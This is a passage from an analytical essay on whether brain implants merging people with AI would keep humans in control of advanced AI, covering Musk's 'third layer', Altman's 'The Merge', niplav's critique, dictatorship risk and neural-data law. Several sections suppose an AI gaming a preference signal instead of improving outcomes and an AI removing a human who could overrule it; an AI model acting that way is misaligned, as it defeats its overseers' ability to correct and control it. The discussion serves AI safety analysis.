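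The rules of the pause would matter as well as its length. A ban on most uses of advanced AI would slow implants too, since their decoders depend on it. A pause would most favour a merger if it let neuroscientists keep using the best existing models but banned anyone from training stronger ones. Brain research might then advance quickly for decades without superhuman AI. This is probably the most realistic way for a merger to come first, but governments would have to enforce the limit on AI for a generation while allowing people to pursue superhuman intelligence by merging brains with machines.

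### If AI progress stalls

AI progress might also slow without anyone deciding to stop it. Electricity, chips or money could run short, or companies might not find a good way to train judgement. Naam's figures and METR's failed test designs are consistent with such a slowdown, although neither shows that one has begun. A slowdown could delay superhuman AI until the 2040s or later, near the experts' median.

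A stall in AI progress would not bring a merger any closer, because the unsolved problems with the brain would remain and engineers would have less help from AI than Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman expect. If AI stalled for 30 years and brain research continued at its historical pace, the most likely outcome is that neither AI nor a merger would produce superhuman intelligence in that time.

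## Would a merger keep people in control of advanced AI, and which people?

A merger probably wouldn't keep people in control of an advanced AI unless the AI was already safe to connect to. A faster connection would let people give instructions and notice problems sooner, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to obey. If the connection could also write to the brain, it would expose the person to influence from the AI and from whichever company runs the implant. Existing laws mostly protect the data a device collects and do little about either kind of influence.

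### Musk's third layer

Musk wants people to merge with AI mainly because he fears that otherwise a small group will monopolise it or it will escape everyone's control. He explained his plan to the writer Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* on Wait But Why. Four years later, niplav still considered the article the most thorough argument that implants could make AI safer.

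In this account, the brain already has two layers. The limbic system produces urges and emotions, and the cortex does most of the reasoning. They often conflict, for example when a woman wants to put off work she knows she should do, but she experiences the struggle as her own. Musk thinks an AI connected to the brain could become a third layer that its user would also regard as part of herself, so arguing with it would feel like thinking something over.

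Musk believes that whether people stay in control depends on the bandwidth between brain and AI. In his view, an AI with a slow connection remains separate from its user, and the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With a fast enough connection, the AI would be part of its user. He expects that billions of people would each have such an AI and would decide the future together.

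A faster connection between a person and an AI doesn't by itself make them want the same thing. An accountant who is stealing from her firm doesn't become honest because the director can reach her faster. It also doesn't help much if the AI feels like part of the person. A smoker's craving for nicotine feels like his own desire, but it can still override his decision to quit.

niplav objects that the limbic system is a poor comparison, because it isn't a more intelligent mind than the cortex with different goals. The two also developed in one body, and neither can survive without the other. A company would train the AI somewhere else, and the AI could keep running after its user died.

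Urban pointed out to Musk that a computer would still think far faster than the person connected to it. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. But researchers have alternatives, such as studying how AI systems reach their decisions or training them to be more reliable. niplav thinks understanding AI systems from the inside is a better use of effort than working on implants.

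Musk also told Urban that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the interface. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reported his estimate that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, and said this wasn't going to happen. The ten years end in 2027, and implant trials still admit only people with disabilities. If superhuman AI comes first, as seems likely, a merger can't protect anyone until the interface is ready.

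### Altman's one team

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore wants people and AI to form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and he calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario".

But nothing in the argument shows how a merger would change the AI's goals. A stronger AI that aims to dominate has little reason to share control, and if it has no such aim, there is no conflict for the merger to prevent. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on niplav's essay, likewise says that creating a safe AI through an implant "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with", so the implant is superfluous. An aligned AI could also build the interface later, if people still wanted one.

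Altman's examples further weaken his argument, because they show machines steering the people who are closely connected to them. He uses "merge" loosely enough to include a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks the process has already begun, since phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admits that he finds it very hard to resist what the algorithms push him to do.

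A better version of the argument relies on timing. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that if an AI were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than if engineers simply programmed them in. That might happen if a weak AI spent years alongside a person and formed its goals from hers before it was powerful enough to do without her. Nobody has tried this, and children don't always adopt the goals of the parents they grow up with. Companies would also have to build advanced AI this way from the start, instead of training it on text and on tasks that a computer can check, as they do now.

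### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Even if merging doesn't give the AI better goals, implants might make people intelligent enough to solve AI alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what its makers or users intend. niplav suggests that very intelligent people might even make superhuman AI unnecessary. But the people building more powerful AI could get the same implants.

Suppose safety researchers need another 15 years to learn how to control superhuman AI, and developers need 10 years to build it. If implants make both groups twice as fast, the safety work takes 7.5 years and the AI arrives in 5, which is still too soon. If only the safety researchers have implants, they finish 2.5 years before the AI arrives. niplav allows that a company with a strong lead in implants could supply them only to people working on safety. Neuralink would be an odd company to do so,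 since Musk also owns an AI developer.

More intelligence also might not change what people choose to build. niplav points out that most AI developers are already very intelligent, and if they are taking an unacceptable risk, they may lack wisdom. But smarter people might better understand the arguments about risk, which would make them somewhat wiser.

### Could a person supply the goals?

A closer connection might let a person supply the AI's values. In one arrangement niplav describes, the AI presents possible outcomes, an implant detects how much the person likes each one, and the AI pursues the favourites. The person could type the same ratings more slowly, so the implant adds more feedback without changing the method. A known weakness of this method is that an AI that aims for a favourable signal may find it easier to influence the signal than to improve the outcome.

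The person could also have the power to overrule the AI. But an AI with different goals would then have a reason to remove her from the system, because she could stop it from achieving them. This objection assumes that the AI pursues its goals as far as it can, as niplav says at the outset. An AI that doesn't might leave her in place, but then she could probably overrule it from a keyboard, without a merger.

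Another idea is to have a person do the long-term planning while the AI handles short tasks. This is more promising because an AI that never plans far ahead has less chance to work towards goals of its own. But planning is slow and involves few messages, so it doesn't require an implant, and a rival who let an AI do the planning might move faster.

niplav concludes that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone with an implant could supervise an AI more quickly, but she would have no method that wasn't available to someone at a keyboard. If the AI's relevant abilities doubled every four months, like METR's time horizon, a twofold advantage would last four months and a tenfold advantage about 13 months.

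One reply is that speed can make a practical difference, because a supervisor who followed an AI's reasoning as it happened might stop a harmful action that she would otherwise discover an hour later. This would help most with a single AI that worked at roughly human speed. She couldn't follow a thousand copies at once, so she would probably need other AI systems to tell her which ones to watch.

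After collecting these arguments, niplav became somewhat more favourable to implants as a safety measure and raised the estimated value of research on them by a factor of about 1.5. niplav remained sceptical overall, and found it worrying that Musk had founded a company on the idea without anyone publishing a clear account of how it would work.

### Teaching AI what people value

A more modest proposal is to use brain recordings as training data. AI companies already ask people to judge their models' answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, and a score out of ten at most 3.3 bits. A device that could detect fifteen such scores at once, for qualities such as funny, boring or disgusting, might supply up to 50 bits per answer, far more than most people would bother to type.

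In *WBE and DRL*, Gwern describes an early form of the idea. A record of where people look while driving could show a neural network which parts of the scene matter, so it wouldn't have to learn this from scratch. Brain recordings could guide the network in a similar way. In the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, Thorsten Zander discusses devices that detect a user's mental state without surgery. Zander coined the term "passive brain–computer interface" for these devices and co-founded a company in the field, so he has an interest in the proposal succeeding.

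Before the device could recognize people's reactions, researchers would have to find out which signals go with which reactions, largely by asking people. Reactions also aren't the same as values. A medical student may feel disgust during an operation she thinks is entirely right. niplav adds that the brain may not store a person's values in a single place.

niplav returned to the subject in a 2023 discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment*, and named Robert Long as someone who takes a different view. Besides repeating earlier objections to merging, niplav disputed the idea that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand human values. On this view, the hard part is getting AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. If that is right, an AI could learn from brain recordings exactly what people want and still not care about it.

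Collecting better data might still help, and it is the most practical of these proposals because the device only has to read brain activity. A cap on the scalp might be enough for some experiments. But wearing a cap for half an hour does not merge a volunteer's brain with a machine.

### A connection that writes

People have a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech and text. niplav argues that nothing has prepared the brain to resist an AI that acts directly on its neurons, so a device that can write to the brain gives an unsafe AI a new way to influence people. A read-only device would remove this danger. The AI would still learn about human psychology from it, and could still influence the user through a screen, as it could without an implant.

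Engineers could reduce the danger by limiting which parts of the brain a device can write to. Stimulating the touch area might feel strange or unpleasant, but it is hard to see how it could change someone's politics. Nobody can currently write a belief into any part of the brain, which protects today's patients, but a deeper merger would require engineers to overcome that limitation. An implant that only reads brain activity would be safest, but it could never be the third layer that Musk describes.

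The user could also have a switch to disconnect the AI. This would protect her from an AI she distrusted, but not from one that had changed what she wanted.

A merger might change people's values without anyone intending harm. A comment on niplav's essay quotes a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who thought a person might keep her original values if the added part worked like the rest of her brain, but that connecting her to a very different kind of program might change how her own brain worked. The same survey mentions Bostrom's worry that people who adopted modules that altered their values could outcompete those who refused. The merged people might then stay in control of AI while caring less and less about what had mattered to them before.

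### Who controls the implant?

A merged person would depend on the company that made her hardware. After Second Sight abandoned its Argus II eye implant, blind users whose devices failed could lose a form of vision they had learned to use. Someone who relied on an implant for part of her memory or reasoning could lose much more. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) suggests that students who depend on chatbots might already experience losing them as a serious but reversible form of brain damage. A person whose brain had reorganised itself around an implant might not recover so easily.

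A company that stays in business also has power over its users. It can raise the subscription price, withdraw a feature or change how the AI behaves. Updates often help users, as Neuralink's better cursor software shows, and someone who refused them all might miss a security fix. But the more of a person's thinking the device does, the more an update resembles a change to the person.

Regulators could prevent some of this by making companies set aside money for repairs and removals, and deposit their designs with a third party who would release them if support ended. These measures would work better for replacing a worn-out battery than for maintaining an AI that runs on thousands of the company's computers.

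### Who owns the AI at the other end?

Musk hopes to prevent a monopoly by spreading AI among billions of people. In Urban's essay, however, the third layer is a customised AI in the cloud, so it runs on somebody else's computers. Torres reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly active users, but OpenAI still decides how to train it. Giving people access to an AI, even through a faster connection, doesn't give them control of it.

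The leading advocates of merging have interests in both brain interfaces and AI. Musk owns both Neuralink and the developer of Grok, and Altman heads OpenAI, which has invested in Merge Labs. A company that sold both the implant and the AI could steer customers towards its own model and would be well placed to collect data on how they reacted to it. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) warns that a trade in neural data could change people's sense of autonomy and identity, and calls for action before the technology arrives.

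A company that owned both the implant and the AI wouldn't necessarily abuse its position. It might make a safer and more reliable connection, and customers could switch if implants worked with any AI. Paradromics has permission to connect its implant to new laptops and phones, which at least makes it easier to keep the implant separate from the computer. But switching would be much harder for someone whose brain had spent years learning to work with one AI.

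Suppose every user did control their own AI. Musk compares this to a world in which everyone comes from Krypton, so Superman is no special threat. The comparison works only if people can defend themselves against each other. Otherwise, even small individual risks add up. If each of a billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. Spreading power protects people against a monopoly, but it can increase the danger from individuals unless defence improves as fast as attack.

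### Who gets to merge?

Musk says that everyone who wants an AI extension could have one. Torres thinks the technology elite would never allow it, because they already separate themselves from other people with gated communities and bunkers. That behavior is weak evidence that they would keep AI extensions from others. Torres is also writing mainly about uploading minds to computers, and a company that sells implants has a reason to want more customers.

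Inequality is more likely to come from some people getting implants years before others. Surgeons can operate on only so many people, and the first consumer implants would probably be expensive. A few years' head start would matter little if implants were merely convenient, but if they gave users a large advantage, those users could use their gains to get further ahead. For example, if their incomes grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, the ratio of their incomes to everyone else's would be 4.6 times as large after ten years (1.20¹⁰/1.03¹⁰).

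niplav thinks that an attempt to create superintelligent people would most likely enhance only a small group. They might become drunk with power, or prove unable to cope with what they discovered. Human values aren't a guarantee of good behaviour, since every dictator has had them.

Altman's post calls for a team whose members care about everyone else, so Torres goes too far in claiming that his best case is one in which everyone left behind is enslaved and eliminated. But he doesn't explain how people who can't afford to merge, or don't want to, would have any influence over those who had merged.

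### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could allow a totalitarian state to last indefinitely. Such states are vulnerable to people who hide their opposition until they can organise, and to officials who change sides. The state could expose both groups by using the devices to read their attitudes, and could write to the brain to punish dissent or suppress the emotions behind it. If the state also had nuclear weapons, other countries couldn't easily overthrow it.

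Rafferty's larger point is that democracies would still sometimes collapse but dictatorships would no longer fall. In a simple model, suppose a democracy has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship each century, and a dictatorship has a 30% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, a quarter of countries are dictatorships (10/(10 + 30)). If the dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy falls to 1%, the share of dictatorships rises to 91%. If it falls to zero, every country eventually becomes a dictatorship, although half the democracies would survive for more than six centuries.

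Rafferty multiplied five probabilities to estimate the risk of permanent global totalitarianism over the next hundred years.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced BCIs become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some countries use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarianism spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
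| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

He compared these totals with an earlier estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan, which works out at about 0.5% per century for lasting global totalitarianism from all causes. But nobody has data for most of the steps, and the product is sensitive to small changes. Halving only the first three cautious estimates would cut the total to about 0.1%. The calculation also doesn't isolate the risk that implants add, since some of these regimes might have lasted without them.

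The technology would have to be far better than today's. Rafferty imagines a government that controls around a fifth of its population, which would take 2 million implants in a country of 10 million people. Forcing that many people to have brain surgery could provoke the resistance that the regime wanted to prevent. A more likely danger is that people would choose implants for other reasons and a government would later take control of the devices. People couldn't rely on the software failing, although software trained on one group might misread another, and some might learn to think about forbidden subjects in ways that it didn't recognise. Neuralink has already moved a movement decoder between people with few changes, and causing someone distress takes much less precision than changing what they believe.

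The stronger objection is that a dictator may not need implants. Cameras, phones and AI can already reveal a great deal about what people think. Rafferty assumed in 2020 that dangerous BCIs were more likely to arrive this century than human-level AI, but given progress since then, the reverse now looks more likely. If AI comes first, it might make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow before the implants exist. The implants would then add to an existing danger, which is still a reason to be careful with devices that write to the brain.

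### What the law covers

Most laws on neurotechnology treat it as a privacy problem. U.S. states have mainly amended their consumer privacy laws so that neural data counts as sensitive (Collins 2026, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor hadn't signed it when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

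Some US states legally protect neural data. In Connecticut, companies generally can't process it unless this is reasonably necessary or the customer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Montana has detailed consent rules for collection, marketing and research. Vermont requires consent, limits the purposes for which companies can use the data and makes them assess the risks, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

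The definitions leave gaps, however. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, objects that many cover only the brain and spinal cord, which could exclude a wristband that reads signals from nerves in the arm. Montana's definition includes those nerves but excludes information that companies infer from the physical effects of neural activity. Solove's larger objection is that AI can infer much about a person's mind from non-neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that some bills cover information inferred from behaviour while others exclude it. A definition that included everything revealing mental activity would cover a large part of what people do online.

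Enforcement is limited too. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that most of the bills introduced in 2026 rely on state attorneys general, though a few, in Illinois and Vermont, would let individuals sue.

For a merger, the most important gap in brain-data privacy laws concerns the AI. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such protections, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect brain data but don't regulate the algorithms or AI that might use it. A privacy law could stop a company from selling a recording of someone's brain activity, but it wouldn't set the goals of the AI in that person's implant or require the company to keep the implant working.

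The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that use neural data unfairly or deceptively, but Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that it must act case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility. The proposed MIND Act would direct the commission to study neural data but wouldn't set rules for companies. The bill was still pending in Congress in April 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), a machine-written news report.

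Another federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state protections. House Republicans introduced it in April 2026 to create a single national privacy standard. According to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would override state privacy laws and wouldn't let individuals sue companies.

UNESCO took a broader approach in its 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, asking countries to protect both neural data and other data that reveal mental states. This answers part of Solove's objection, but the recommendation isn't binding. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) gives an example of what a national law would have to deal with. A headset records a brain signal, software classifies the wearer as distracted, and another system rates him unsuitable for a job. He may have agreed to the recording without realising that anyone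 could use it this way.

In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for bans on coercive uses of neurotechnology, in a report described by Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You*. The report warns that governments could obtain data from consumer devices or use it as evidence in court. Such bans would address Rafferty's concern more directly than a consumer privacy law would, but a government that wanted to control its citizens' thoughts would be unlikely to adopt them.

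Chile went further than most countries by amending its constitution to protect brain activity, as HeadTopics' *Neurodatos* reports. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. A constitutional right gives judges a basis for protecting more than privacy, but they would still have to decide how it applies to an AI that does part of someone's thinking. China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024. The guidelines advise researchers but don't give consumers an enforceable right to repairs or to a choice of AI.

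Few of these measures distinguish between devices that read brain signals and devices that send signals to the brain, but a citizens' jury in Britain did. The country's data protection regulator commissioned the jury to consider neurotechnology. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the 20 jurors wanted stricter standards, including medical-grade testing, for devices that send signals to the brain. They accepted lower barriers for read-only consumer devices. The jury met online three times, and its findings have no legal force.

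## Must a merger of people and machines happen at all?

A merger that would make people superhumanly intelligent doesn't have to happen. A minimal merger already has, since about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). But people who call the merger inevitable usually mean that large numbers of healthy people will join their brains to computers, whatever they prefer now. They argue from physics, people's existing habits, the history of medicine, and competition.

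### Altman's argument from physics

Altman wrote in his 2017 post that the merge "probably cannot be stopped". His reasoning comes to this:

1. Scientists eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow.
2. The laws of physics allow superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces.
3. Therefore all three will happen, unless people destroy themselves first.

He supports the opening premise only with the words "as we have learned". People easily recall inventions that were once called impossible, but not the ones that nobody ever built. The premise also can't be refuted, because a technology that hasn't appeared after 500 years might still appear later.

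People also abandon technologies that work. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since. Engineers still knew how to build one, but the flights cost too much. A brain implant for healthy people could also work and still be abandoned because it is too expensive.

Even if Altman is right about all three technologies, people and machines might not merge. Companies could improve today's brain–machine interfaces for decades while selling them only to patients. His "eventually" also doesn't specify when the technologies will arrive or in what order. If superhuman AI arrived in 2032 and a deep brain interface in 2300, his prediction would be correct, but the merger would have played no part in producing the first superhuman intelligence.

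The same post describes a future without a successful merge, in which people are the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) Altman also asks for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if nobody's decisions mattered. So he may mean only that the technologies are inevitable, while people still choose what to do with them. That claim is easier to defend, but it makes the merger a choice.

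### Has the merge already started?

Another argument is Altman's claim that the merge has already begun through phones and social media feeds. If being steered by a device counts as merging with it, billions of people have already partly merged with theirs.

This works only if "merge" includes heavy use of a device. Altman uses the word for anything from friendship with a chatbot to uploading brains to the cloud, which Torres reports he called the "full-on-crazy version" in 2016. Evidence that one kind of merger is happening isn't evidence that the other will. Starting a merger doesn't guarantee finishing it, either. Altman himself says he was getting extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

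The philosopher Andy Clark has a more careful version of the idea. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, he wrote that he had no implants and didn't even wear glasses, yet was slowly becoming a cyborg because human minds are built to combine with tools. Clark and Chalmers devised the best-known example, retold in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, in which two people go to a museum. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has dementia, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he uses for everything he wants to remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as Inga's neurons do for her, and is therefore part of his mind.

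If they are right, a merger in this sense is unavoidable because it happened long ago. First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a review of Clark's later book, quotes him as saying that the mind has not been confined to the body since people first spoke. But his view makes surgery look less necessary, because if a notebook in Otto's pocket can be part of his mind, a computer on a desk can be part of its user's mind.

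Clark's examples also differ from a partnership with superhuman AI. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the brain "remains the core and currently the most active element" of the extended system. Otto's notebook, for example, doesn't plan his day. If an AI did most of the thinking, calling the person an extension of the AI would be at least as natural as the reverse.

The blogger Hudson replied to Altman that if using tools counts, the merge has "already started in crows". He proposed looking instead for technical progress with no human directly involved, such as software that discovers new materials or better algorithms. AI has since made much more such progress, but it would be strange to call it a merger, because people are doing less of the work. Kurzweil doesn't treat using a phone as a completed merger either. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins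 Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes him as wanting to "merge the smartphone with the brain", which implies that the two haven't merged yet.

### From patients to healthy customers

Implant makers begin with patients, and many people expect them to end up serving everyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies develop implants for people with severe disabilities, and make them safer and more capable with each generation.
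2. At some point, an implant will offer a healthy person enough to justify the surgery.
3. There is no clear line between treatment and enhancement, so regulators and surgeons won't be able to keep healthy customers away.
4. Therefore healthy people will get implants.

Neuralink intends to merge people with machines. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that the company hoped to put its device in a healthy person by 2030. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, was still working towards that date in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

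Neuralink's financial plans are more medical. Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* (2025) describes a presentation to investors that forecast 20,000 implants a year by 2031 and annual revenue of at least $1 billion, or about $50,000 per implant. The three products were for communication, blindness, and tremor or Parkinson's disease. At 20,000 implants a year, Neuralink would need 50 years to reach a million people, even if all of them were healthy.

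The line between treatment and enhancement is blurred, especially in old age. An implant that helped a 75-year-old with a failing memory would interest a 60-year-old who had started forgetting names. American doctors are also allowed to use an approved device for purposes the regulator hasn't approved. If healthy people start getting implants for their minds, it will probably begin this way.

Older neural implants haven't spread from patients to healthy people, however. Cochlear implants have been on sale since the 1980s. Surgeons now offer them to people with milder hearing loss than before, but people with good hearing don't ask for one, because the sound is coarser than a healthy ear provides and the operation can destroy natural hearing. Doctors have extended deep brain stimulation from tremor to Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it hasn't become a product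 for healthy people.

Cosmetic surgery did spread from injured people to healthy ones. Surgeons developed many of its methods to rebuild the faces of soldiers wounded in the First World War, and healthy people now have millions of cosmetic operations a year. Surgeons can give a healthy customer a smaller nose, but nobody can yet offer her better reasoning. If someone could, the history of cosmetic surgery suggests that plenty of people would accept the risks and that surgeons would be willing to operate.

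### Do healthy people want a brain chip?

In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% of US adults said they would not want a brain chip that let them process information more quickly and accurately, and 20% said they would. While 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good. The survey ran from 1 to 7 November 2021 with a nationally representative sample of 10,260 people, according to Pew's *Computer chips in human brains*.

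In a newer survey, YouGov (2024) asked people in 17 markets whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology became commercially available. In another, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) asked 806 UK adults which type of BCI they would consider for various purposes (*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*). Participants could choose more than one type, so the table gives each answer as a share of all 806 people.

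| Survey | Purpose of the implant | Would want or consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, 2021 | Faster, more accurate processing of information | 20% |
| YouGov, 17 markets, 2024 | None stated | 20% |
| YouGov, US and Britain | None stated | 11% in each |
| YouGov, India | None stated | 38% |
| El-Osta and colleagues, UK, 2023–24 | Better memory, attention and similar abilities | 13% |
| El-Osta and colleagues, UK, 2023–24 | Complete paralysis | 78% |

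Pew described a benefit and YouGov didn't, so the American figures of 20% and 11% don't show that people have turned against implants. YouGov's Indian sample was urban, so the enthusiasm there may not extend to the whole country. The UK participants were volunteers, mostly from an online research panel, and 65% had never heard of BCIs. Many of these opinions are probably not firmly held.

Public support for brain implants depends heavily on their purpose. Pew found that 77% of Americans favoured implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them to treat mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought, while 42% opposed them. This was the least popular of Pew's examples and the closest to the fast link Musk recommends for everyone.

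People might change their minds if a product worked well. In Pew's survey, 53% said brain chips would be more acceptable without surgery, and 59% if the user could turn the effects on and off. In the UK survey, 390 people would consider a device to improve their mental abilities if it needed no surgery, nearly four times as many as would consider an implant. There may be a large market for the benefits of merging, but most buyers would prefer something removable.

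### Would competition force people to merge?

Competition could push people to get implants they don't want. If implants gave workers a large advantage, employers would favour those who had them, and others would have to choose between surgery and falling behind. Eventually nearly everyone would get one. In Pew's survey, 62% of Americans expected widespread brain chips to make people more productive at work, and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one.

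People do face pressure to adopt new technology. Nobody has to own a smartphone, but refusing gets more inconvenient as banks and employers come to assume that everyone has one. The size of the advantage from a brain implant is doubtful, though, because someone without one could still use AI. The fair comparison is between two people with the same AI, only one of whom has it connected to her brain.

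Even a perfect link wouldn't give a decisive advantage to the doctor who spent 12 minutes of every hour moving information, because a rival with a keyboard could match her output by working a quarter longer. The link would help more if the AI did more of the thinking, but her clinic would then have less reason to employ either doctor. So competition favours implants only while the link saves a lot of time and the human still improves the result.

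Price matters too. At Neuralink's projected $50,000 per implant, an employer could instead pay for a $200-a-month AI subscription for about 21 years.

Implants also have to compete with devices that people can take off. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI with their thoughts, through a band around the head. She works for Conduit, which trains models to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text. She imagines a scene in 2027 in which she glances at a plot with confusing labels and an AI agent corrects them, without her forming the request in words. She calls her scenes optimistic but highly plausible. Will Biederman, the founder of another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, told Infobae that "nobody really wants a hole in the head". His company plans a wearable device that uses ultrasound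 to track blood flow in the brain.

Both have an interest in saying that surgery is unnecessary, and both have to get a useful signal through the skull. But if either succeeds, competition would push people towards removable headbands, and wearing one isn't merging with a machine in the strict sense.

Governments can also limit the pressure to get implants. Pew notes that some US states have banned employers from requiring workers to have implanted devices. Such a law protects a worker from a direct order, but not from losing a promotion to a colleague who volunteered. It also doesn't stop foreign armies from using implants. If implants gave soldiers or weapons designers a decisive advantage, governments would be under much greater pressure to allow them, and perhaps to require them.

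### Ball's case for closer fusion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a different argument in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024. His main claim is that people will need to merge with machines if they want to keep their grasp on the world, not that they will do so.

Ball expects everyone to have an AI assistant at first, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then 100, then 1,000. He expects these systems to deal with each other in ways that people can't follow in detail. He thinks governments could impose hard limits on AI only through extraordinary surveillance and coercion, and suspects they won't try for now. He concludes that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up.

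Even if people need to merge with machines, they may never do it. Ball accepts that people could lose their primacy, and he doesn't know whether any of these technologies would let them keep pace with AI.

His idea of fusion is also much wider than a merger in the strict sense. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as headsets and earphones that might one day read brain signals, and suggests that a breakthrough in user interface design might be enough. His main example of a technology that transformed human thought is writing, which required no implants. Even if he is right that people need a closer connection to AI, they may not need to connect it directly to their brains.

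Ball compares the user to the chief executive of a vast organisation, but chief executives already run companies whose work they can't follow in detail. They rely on summaries, auditors and managers who check each other. People could supervise AI in a similar way if the reports they received were honest, which an implant wouldn't ensure.

He is more persuasive about tacit knowledge, the things people know but can't easily explain. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. If an AI could detect that from her brain activity, it would learn something she couldn't have typed. Researchers would have to show that brain signals contain such knowledge in a usable form. Even if the signals do, a device that only reads brain activity would be enough, perhaps one outside the skull.

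The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) complains that people almost always describe the merge as inevitable, and includes Ball among those who think resistance is futile. Ball is less certain in his 2024 essay. He worries most about whether people will be able to opt out. He hopes they will, and expects them to need the government's protection, because in an open market those who merged might outcompete them, "perhaps comically so". If governments can provide that protection, people can avoid merging, though refusing might be expensive.

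### Gene editing and cloning

People have held back from technologies that are physically possible. One is heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries prohibit the practice. Although many laboratories have the basic tools, it is not an established treatment anywhere.

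Human cloning is the other case. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, showed that scientists could clone a mammal from an adult's cell, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced that it had cloned monkeys. Thirty years after Dolly, there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned person.

The public has been about as uneasy about brain chips as about gene editing. In a Pew survey of 4,726 US adults, 69% were worried about chips that improve thinking and 68% about editing babies' genes to prevent disease (UPI, 2016). But only 34% were enthusiastic about the chips, compared with 49% for gene editing. Regulators would also have more opportunities to intervene with chips, because an implant requires a factory, a neurosurgeon and years of software support.

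But restraint would be harder to maintain for implants in other ways. An adult who wants an implant can consent, whereas an edited or cloned child can't. Implants also have an accepted medical use, so companies will keep improving the hardware even if governments forbid enhancement. And an edited embryo takes about twenty years to become a worker or a soldier, while an implant that greatly improved reasoning might help its user within months, so rival companies and countries would have much more reason to break the rules. The two cases show that governments and scientists can hold back a technology that few people urgently want, but they are weaker evidence about one that gives its users power over everyone else.

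### Delay and a determined minority

Defenders of inevitability can reply that all restraint is temporary. If the limits on enhancement had a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance that they had failed would reach about 50% after 34 years and 87% after a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Over a thousand years, failure would be almost certain.

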